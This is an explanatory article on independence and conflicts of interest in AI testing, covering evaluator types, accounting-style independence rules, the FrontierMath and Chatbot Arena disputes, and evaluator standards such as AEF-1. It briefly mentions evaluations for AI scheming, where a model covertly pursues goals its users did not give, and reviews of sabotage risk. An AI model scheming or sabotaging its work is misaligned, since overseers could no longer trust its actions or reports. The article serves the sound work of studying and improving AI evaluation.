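# Independent review and conflicts of interest in AI testing and risk measurement

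## What makes a test of an AI system independent?

Independent review of AI is the testing, auditing and critique of AI systems by people who did not build them and do not gain from the result. The field is small. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run most of the safety tests on them. These companies usually decide which outsiders may check the work, and often pay for those checks. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the testing group Humane Intelligence, on the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

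### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions or tasks that produces a score. In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to get around a model's safeguards. Other evaluations give the model a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets.

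An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated standards, and may include evaluations. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification in all industries published by two international standards bodies, makes a similar distinction. It defines testing as determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure, and auditing as gathering information to determine how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand.

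Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards once a model passes some level of hacking skill. An evaluation could show that the model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. An auditor would check whether the exercises were the right ones, whether the company interpreted the score correctly, and whether it then kept its promise. These checks require more than access to the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor may need incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can offer. They surveyed practice in December 2025 and found that outsiders mostly measured models and seldom looked at how a company governs itself.

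### First, second and third parties

The standards bodies ISO and IEC classify testing by the tester's interest in the product. First-party testing is done by the organisation that provides the product. Second-party testing is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. Third-party testing is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

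An outside consultant who acts for an AI provider and under its control still counts as a first party. Regulators that protect consumers count as second parties, because they represent the people who use the product.

In AI, "third-party" can have a looser meaning. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term even to outside specialists who extend a developer's own testing. A red-teaming firm that works under a developer's control could therefore be a third party in the Forum's sense but a first party to a standards body. Readers who see "third-party tested" in a company's announcement should check which meaning the company intended.

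Here, a third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests or audits a developer's systems and is neither part of the developer nor its customer. This definition doesn't specify who pays the evaluator, who chooses the tests, or whether staff at either organisation used to work for the other.

Several kinds of organisation can test AI systems independently. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Private firms also test AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues expect accountants, law firms and security companies to join them. Governments run testing institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party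 evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Government institutes are less clearly independent, because their governments may also buy these models for their own offices.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested the other's models. Each tester was a separate company, but a competitor can gain from a bad result, and a competitor that expects to be tested next has a reason to be lenient.

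### Conflict of interest, and four kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a tie of money, career, relationship or access that a reasonable observer would expect to bias an evaluator's judgement. Such a tie is a conflict even if nobody shows that the judgement was wrong.

Accountants have debated independence for longer than anyone in AI. Their *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), has a role in more than 130 jurisdictions. The code distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. To be independent in appearance, an auditor must avoid circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's integrity, objectivity or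 scepticism. Most rules address appearance because no one can directly observe an auditor's state of mind.

ISO/IEC draws a related distinction between impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, and independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority. A tester can have one without the other, since some employees judge their own company's product fairly and some outsiders decide on the result before they begin testing.

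It helps to split independence in AI testing into four kinds, because an evaluator can easily have three and lack the fourth. The cases in the table are invented.

| Kind of independence | What it requires | How it can fail while the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The evaluator's income and investments do not depend on the developer. | A testing firm picks its own methods and sees everything it asks for, but one developer supplies most of its revenue. |
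| Organisational | The developer has no authority over the evaluator. | A charity with its own endowment tests a model, but the developer appoints half of the charity's board. |
| Personal | The people who do the work have no close ties to the developer through career, friendship or family. | A government institute gives the job to a scientist who left the developer's safety team three months ago. |
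| Method and access | The evaluator chooses what to test and how, and can see enough to do it properly. | A self-funded non-profit may run only the developer's own tests, on a version of the model that the developer picked. |

The fourth kind of independence, which concerns access, may be the scarcest in AI, although discussions of auditing usually start with money. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and that a developer that shares non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The developer can also withhold access next time, just as it can withhold payment. A non-profit that refuses every payment may still soften a report because it hopes to test the next model early. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues think it is not enough to make an evaluator's fee independent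 of the result.

The four kinds also conflict with one another. The people who know most about how these systems work have often worked at the companies that build them, and many hold shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors. A company's internal audit team, unlike an outside critic, can see nearly everything but answers to the company. Such teams are still useful. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes a checklist that largely follows guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and lists internal review by someone not involved in development. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless say that internal audit alone does not meet their threshold for independence. That seems right if the purpose is to convince outsiders, who cannot tell whether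 an internal team is being candid or compliant.

### Five threats

The four kinds describe an evaluator's position. Accountants also classify the ways judgement can be compromised, and their categories apply well to AI testing. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists five such threats. The AI examples here are again invented.

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will improperly influence the reviewer. An evaluator wants the contract for the next model.
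- Self-review is the threat that reviewers will not properly judge earlier work by themselves or their colleagues. A group designs a biology test for a developer, and a year later assesses a safety argument that rests on that test.
- Advocacy is the threat that a reviewer will promote a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. A firm helps a developer to argue against a bill, then audits the developer's safety record.
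- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the reviewer too sympathetic. An evaluator spends a year at a desk among the engineers whose work is under review.
- Intimidation is the threat that pressure, real or perceived, will deter the reviewer from acting objectively. A developer hints that a harsh report will end a group's early access.

One situation can pose several threats to independence. People most often miss self-review, because it can arise without money or friendship, from a natural reluctance to find fault with one's own work. Intimidation can also come from legal risk. At a 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, the researcher Deb Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation as a barrier for AI auditors, and other speakers called for laws to shield good-faith testers from liability.

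IESBA allows accountants to accept work that involves some threats to their independence. The accountant identifies each threat and considers whether a knowledgeable and objective third party would find it acceptable. If not, the accountant has to remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard such as an additional reviewer, or turn the work down.

### What outside testers are for

How much independence outside work needs depends on what it is meant to add. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions that such work can serve. The distinctions are useful, but the Forum's account is best read as the developers' view of what outsiders can contribute, because its member firms develop the models that would be assessed.

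Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, most directly by running the same tests again. This makes most sense when a result is surprising or close to a decision threshold, such as when a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at AI research. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeat runs often reveal errors in the original test's setup or show that small changes in wording shift the score.

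A reviewer can also examine the method without testing the model. This means checking, for example, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology, and whether hacking exercises measure real offensive skill or a knack for puzzles. Or the reviewer can check the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for leaps such as treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR did this kind of review on an Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by its models. Each approach misses some problems. A review of methods will not catch a bug that appears only when the test runs, and a review of documents shows how safeguards are meant to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

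Robustness means testing the same claim by another method, which the outsider chooses. METR uses its own sets of tasks to measure autonomous research ability. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims other than the ones its users gave it. Attacks on a model's safeguards also count as robustness tests. A result that two teams reach by different methods deserves more trust than either team's result alone.

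The Forum says in-house assessors may do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Such assessors can use a different method, but they can't provide outside confirmation of the result. A reader who sees "robustness" in a safety report therefore needs to know whether it refers to a check by a different method or confirmation by an outsider.

Supplementation means adding expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist might point out a risk that AI researchers would not recognise, or help to design a test for it. The Frontier Model Forum says this work is more about building tailored assessments for the developer than evaluating safety claims. If the developer also controls the work, it is first-party testing under the ISO/IEC definitions, however eminent the specialist is. This is acceptable, but it becomes a problem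 if the company cites the specialist's involvement as outside confirmation or later hires the same specialist to confirm the results. The second case is a clear example of the self-review threat.

### The case for outsiders and the case for the developer

The argument for outside review rests partly on incentives. A developer wants to release its model quickly, but it also judges whether the model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also point to groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves, even without bad faith.

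Using outsiders also has practical benefits. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) expect outsiders to bring wider expertise and new approaches, and to find flaws faster because more people are looking. Evaluators who work with several companies can compare those companies. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. This shows that outsiders can help, but not how much the developers would have missed without them.

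There are also good arguments for developers testing their own systems. Their staff know how the model works and can test it throughout training, long before an outsider could start. Sharing an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards, creates a security risk and may expose trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. In 2024, NTIA accepted that internal evaluations were more mature than external ones at the time. It also recorded the concern that a company may examine itself less thoroughly if it expects to publish the results. It still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, because people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving and because public trust depends on independence.

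Few people in this debate want only internal or only outside testing. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them, and Brundage and colleagues say the same of audits. They disagree about how much discretion developers should have. The Forum writes of outside assessment "where appropriate", with developers choosing when it happens and how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they want governments to supervise the auditors. This group also has an interest in the outcome, since it includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if auditing became routine.

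## Have conflicts of interest distorted AI test results?

Proving that a conflict of interest has biased a result requires comparing the published score with the score a disinterested tester would have got. Outsiders can rarely do this in AI because they seldom have the same model, questions and settings as the developer. The best-documented disputes are about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. These disputes mostly concern how capable models are, and there is much less evidence about tests for danger.

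### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished, and many people assumed that no AI company had seen them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Crouse (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's o3* that most rival models scored around 2%. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

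Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them all and could see them and their solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had told only some of them.

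Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in reply to the LessWrong post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters pointed out that a developer with the questions and answers could honor this promise and still test trial versions of a model on them, then keep whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI used its copy to test o3 in-house, but no public evidence shows whether it also used the problems to guide development.

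The held-out set was meant to detect this kind of advantage. If access to the solutions had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on problems whose solutions the company holds than on the rest. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought the plan was a sham because OpenAI would still see the text of the 50 held-out problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. His objection to the original design was fair, but for Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, Epoch gave OpenAI 28 problems with solutions and kept the other 20 entirely to itself.

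Epoch has since reported separate scores for the two groups of problems.

| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company had never seen, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The gap is reversed on Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps as statistically significant.

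These comparisons can't rule out a modest advantage. Epoch holds back the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the gap in scores between the two groups of problems has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. An advantage much smaller than 15 points would usually go undetected. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. A stronger check would compare the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for its rivals' models on the same problems.

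In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. This score can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 25%, because both the model and the test had changed. A news report carried by BusinessGhana quoted Epoch's explanation that one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the other 290. It also quoted the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, as saying that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's figure was wrong, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and OpenAI never released the model that scored 25%.

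Ordinary mistakes appear to have affected FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's money is known to have. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. A model from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ranked first.

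Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. When it reports new scores, Epoch now often states which problems OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that OpenAI also paid for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, that Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have been clients, and that Epoch invests some of its funds in AI stocks. Readers can now weigh these ties, which they couldn't do in 2024. The failure to disclose in 2024 is the only fault anyone has established in the FrontierMath case.

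### Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts these wins and losses into a score for each model. On Arena's scale, a model with a 15-point lead over another should win about 52% of their contests.

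When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard wasn't the one the public could download. Meta had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and added the public version for separate testing. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

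This is the clearest case of distortion in the public record. The votes were real, but readers attributed the score to a product that had not received it. The distortion did not require a biased outside tester, because the developer chose which model to submit.

### How private testing raises a score

Arena also lets companies test unreleased models under code names. The company sees each model's score before deciding which one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice in records of about two million contests between 243 models. They sampled contests from January to March 2025 and traced the code-named models to their makers. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release, and Google had tested ten. The researchers found none from academic groups.

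Private testing can inflate a score even if every voter is honest. Suppose a company enters ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant's score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is usually too high. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so a company that publishes only the highest can expect to report about 1,215.

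| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected inflation if the noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. Noise of 10 points is also realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena, and one scored 1,052 while the other scored 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them.

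Their simulation gave much larger effects, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary gives about 100 points from testing only ten. Arena replied, correctly, that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. For a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, well above the noise in the experiment with identical copies.

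Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one may be a real improvement. Arena made this point too, and said it is good to help companies find their best model. But a variant can also win because it suits the tastes of Arena's voters, without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on different mixes of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

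Arena also said that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was just noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Arena's better argument was that voting continues after release. New votes don't share the chance errors that made a variant look best, so they dilute the inflation. If half the votes behind a score were cast after release, a 15-point inflation falls to about 7 or 8 points. Arena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as more votes arrive. Both sides accept that the inflation exists, but they disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts.

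Several of the critics also had a conflict of interest, because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests, and they disclosed this. Their conflict is a reason to check their choice of examples and their more dramatic estimates, but the selection arithmetic is valid regardless of who does it.

### What Arena changed

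In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, adopted a rule for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. It would mark their scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. By April 2026 the rule covered any model with votes from before its release (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Companies that want a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release.

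These rules address both the noise and the kind of substitution that Meta made. However, Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. Without the unpublished scores, readers can't tell whether a model did well on the first attempt or was the best of 30 variants. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena had skipped this point in its first response to the paper.

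Arena also sells private evaluations to companies it ranks. Sacra's investor research, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, treats this as a threat to public trust in the leaderboard. These sales clearly look like a conflict of interest, but they aren't evidence that anyone has bought a higher rank.

### What developers leave out

Developers can also mislead with accurate scores by choosing which results to report. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared developers' own reports with outside evaluations on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They found that developers' reporting was sparse and had declined in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but could not report facts that only the developer knows, such as where its training data came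 from.

This is good evidence that the two groups report different things, but weak evidence about why. A company may skip a test because it expects an embarrassing result, or because the test is expensive and no customer has asked for it. A count of published tests doesn't show which reason applies.

Even when developers and outsiders run the same benchmark, their scores may not be comparable. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, has 500 tasks. For a time, OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them, while Anthropic moved to the full set. Companies have also differed in the tools they gave their models and in how many runs they averaged. Each choice can be reasonable, but a developer that makes several of them after seeing the results could pick a flattering combination. Outsiders with enough access can sometimes challenge a developer's interpretation, as METR did with an Anthropic risk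 report.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Most reports of drug trials name their funders, and many trials address similar questions, so researchers can compare the results of company-funded trials with those of other trials. The largest review of this research was published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It drew on 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

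The Cochrane reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by picking a weak competing treatment or an outcome on which its drug does well. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

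More recent trials show a related pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the percentages give a better sense of the practical size of the difference. Making the protocol public didn't seem to remove the pattern. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

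A paper can also disclose who funded it without saying what the funder did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, with each other or with other drugs. Industry funded at least 95 of these trials, but only 20 of the 95 reports described the funder's role. In 19 of those 20, the funder had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the paper.

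The drug evidence is a good reason to expect sponsored AI tests to favour their sponsors too. AI developers make similar choices about what to compare, measure and publish, and they can often try more variations at lower cost. But the figure of 1.27 can't be applied to AI, because it describes how often trials reach a favourable result, not how many points a benchmark score gains, and there is no comparable collection of sponsored and unsponsored AI tests. The drug studies also mostly show correlation. An experiment that changes who pays the tester, such as one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, is better evidence of cause.

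Distorted results are often easier to correct in AI than in medicine, because outsiders can often repeat a capability test within days of a model's release. Safety test results are harder to correct. A developer usually wants a high score for mathematics but may want a low one for skill at making weapons, and the developer can get a low score by not trying very hard to draw out the model's abilities. Outsiders often can't repeat these tests, because doing so may require a version of the model without its safeguards or questions that are too dangerous to publish.

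## What do conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators require?

Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's safety tests, so they often have to judge the evaluator instead. Conflict-of-interest rules make that easier. A rule can prohibit a tie between an evaluator and a developer, or allow it and require the evaluator to disclose it. Disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented the main complaint about FrontierMath, but it leaves the tie in place. A reader who learns that an evaluator owns shares in the developer has reason to doubt the result but can't tell how much to discount it.

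Rules for AI evaluators prohibit a few ties and mostly rely on disclosure for the rest. Financial auditing rules prohibit many more ties.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum (AEF) is a network of twelve organisations that promote independent testing of AI. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the AEF published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist. Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. New York City, by contrast, defines an independent auditor in its rules on automated hiring tools.

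Section 2.2 of AEF-1 sets the condition that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). A testing firm owned by the developer would clearly fail. It is less clear when a developer that is a large customer gains financial control, because the condition itself doesn't specify a share of the evaluator's income.

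Section 2.4 deals with ties that fall short of control. Evaluators meet it if they have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", so an evaluator can have a conflict and still comply by telling readers about it. One more specific item requires the evaluator to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Another is a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

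Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. METR did so for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, has published an explanation of how it meets the standard. Readers can compare these answers with the public record, but someone has to make the effort.

The organisations that follow AEF-1 also helped to write it. SecureBio says it co-developed the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed. These organisations brought practical experience to the rules, but they also have an interest in rules that they can meet without changing much. An established evaluator might equally favour strict rules that keep out new competitors, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious.

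### Stricter conditions

In September 2026, after several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders with continuing access inside a company, close to an employee's. The letter sets some firmer limits than section 2.2 of AEF-1. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, should not own or govern these evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

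These limits apply to frontier companies in general, including competitors of the company under test. "Other" business presumably means anything apart from the evaluation itself, so an evaluator could earn large testing fees from a developer but couldn't also advise it on product design. This condition matters most for big consultancies. Anthropic has named Accenture as one of its evaluators, and any consultancy that helps clients install a developer's products has a stake in that developer's reputation.

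The letter also requires evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts. Mitigating a conflict means acting to reduce it, such as by moving a person to other work. METR similarly says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain. To decide which conflicts matter, its staff write down the full details of each one and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The accountants' code also uses the judgement of a reasonable outsider, but METR applies this test to itself.

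A short disclosure can be useful. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, it opened its summary with a short note disclosing that Anthropic had not paid for the work, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the draft, and that METR had approved the final text. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had not paid would have thought the summary more independent than it was.

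Developers have also begun to publish criteria. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is clearer than AEF-1's duty to disclose. But the developer sets this standard for choosing its own evaluators and also decides whether they meet it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system, in which auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period before starting work on the other side. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement and research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

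Their proposal differs most from AEF-1 on enforcement. They want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialisms. As a further incentive to comply, auditors would get legal protection for good-faith work only if they followed established best practices. As with AEF-1, some of the authors are evaluators themselves, while others work for UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company.

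### How financial auditors handle the same ties

Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Firms that audit US public companies must register with the PCAOB, which inspects their work and can discipline them. They must also name in a public filing the partner who led each audit, so investors can find out who was responsible.

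The international code of ethics for accountants prohibits an audit firm, the members of the audit team, and those members' spouses and dependants from owning any shares in the client, even if they disclose the shares.

Rules about employment depend more on the job. The code keeps people off an audit team if, during the period the audit covers, they were directors or officers of the client or had significant influence over its accounts. For earlier or less important jobs, the firm has to assess the threat to independence. A cooling-off period applies to people who move from the audit firm to the client. In the United States, a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the year before the current audit began.

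Auditors also have to tell their firm when they enter job negotiations with a client. The firm can then take them off the audit before they have to judge a future employer.

US law bars audit firms from doing many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. They may not keep a client's books or design its financial systems, for example, because they could end up auditing their own work. A rule based on the same reasoning would bar an AI evaluator from designing a developer's safeguards and then reporting on whether they work.

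The rules on fees are looser than the strict rules on owning even a few of a client's shares. Under the international code, if a listed company, bank or similar client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign. British rules are stricter and prevent a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's income. Under both the international and British rules, the client still pays the auditor, and the fee may be worth far more than a small shareholding.

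SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to step aside under accountants' rules because its staff have social ties with AI company employees. The comparison is useful, but it makes the rules sound more precise than they are. They contain specific provisions for spouses, partners and relatives, while firms assess friendships case by case under the general threat of familiarity.

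### Why AI evaluators would struggle with a fee limit

A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models can't easily avoid depending on a few clients for its income.

An evaluator whose income comes entirely from equal client fees needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and ten to keep each at 10%. If only five developers will pay for this kind of testing, they can provide at most 75% of the evaluator's income under a 15% limit, and half under a 10% limit. The rest has to come from donors, governments or other businesses, which may have interests of their own.

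A strict limit could therefore push evaluators into less specialised work. It could also favour large consultancies, which would earn only a small part of their revenue from a testing contract but are more likely to sell the developer something else. A limit that tightened over several years, as in the accountants' international code, would give a new evaluator time to find other clients.

Fee limits also don't reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to test the model before release.

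### The shortage of qualified people

The main objection to strict rules on employment and shares is that they could leave too few qualified auditors. Cooling-off periods also do more harm in AI than in accounting, because an AI researcher's knowledge goes out of date faster. Training methods and safeguards may change completely during a one-year wait.

But the cooling-off period doesn't reduce the financial interest of someone who keeps shares in their former employer. Selling the shares removes that interest at once, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell. This is a good reason to have separate rules for shares and past employment. Evaluators could ban shareholding immediately and keep the cooling-off period fairly short.

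Another answer is to give people who recently worked for the company a smaller role. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting when an auditor lacks expertise. An auditor could hire a former employee this way to answer a narrow technical question, such as how the company's training records are organised. Someone without that tie would choose the tests, draw the conclusions and sign the report.

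Similarly, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects, as Bak-Coleman points out. But an expert can influence a decision without voting on it. Using a subcontractor is safest when someone else can check the answer, because if the former employee is the only person who understands the training records, the rest of the team has to take that person's word for what they contain.

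### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, has published the most detailed criticism of AEF-1. He first criticized the AEF's members, arguing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026) that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved with the AEF replied by sending him AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with a second essay, arguing that the standard has large gaps.

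He complains that AEF-1 ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, by his count, and about a third are to its authors' own work. Medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy is about a page long. Length doesn't make a standard worse, but the comparison with medicine supports some of his more specific objections.

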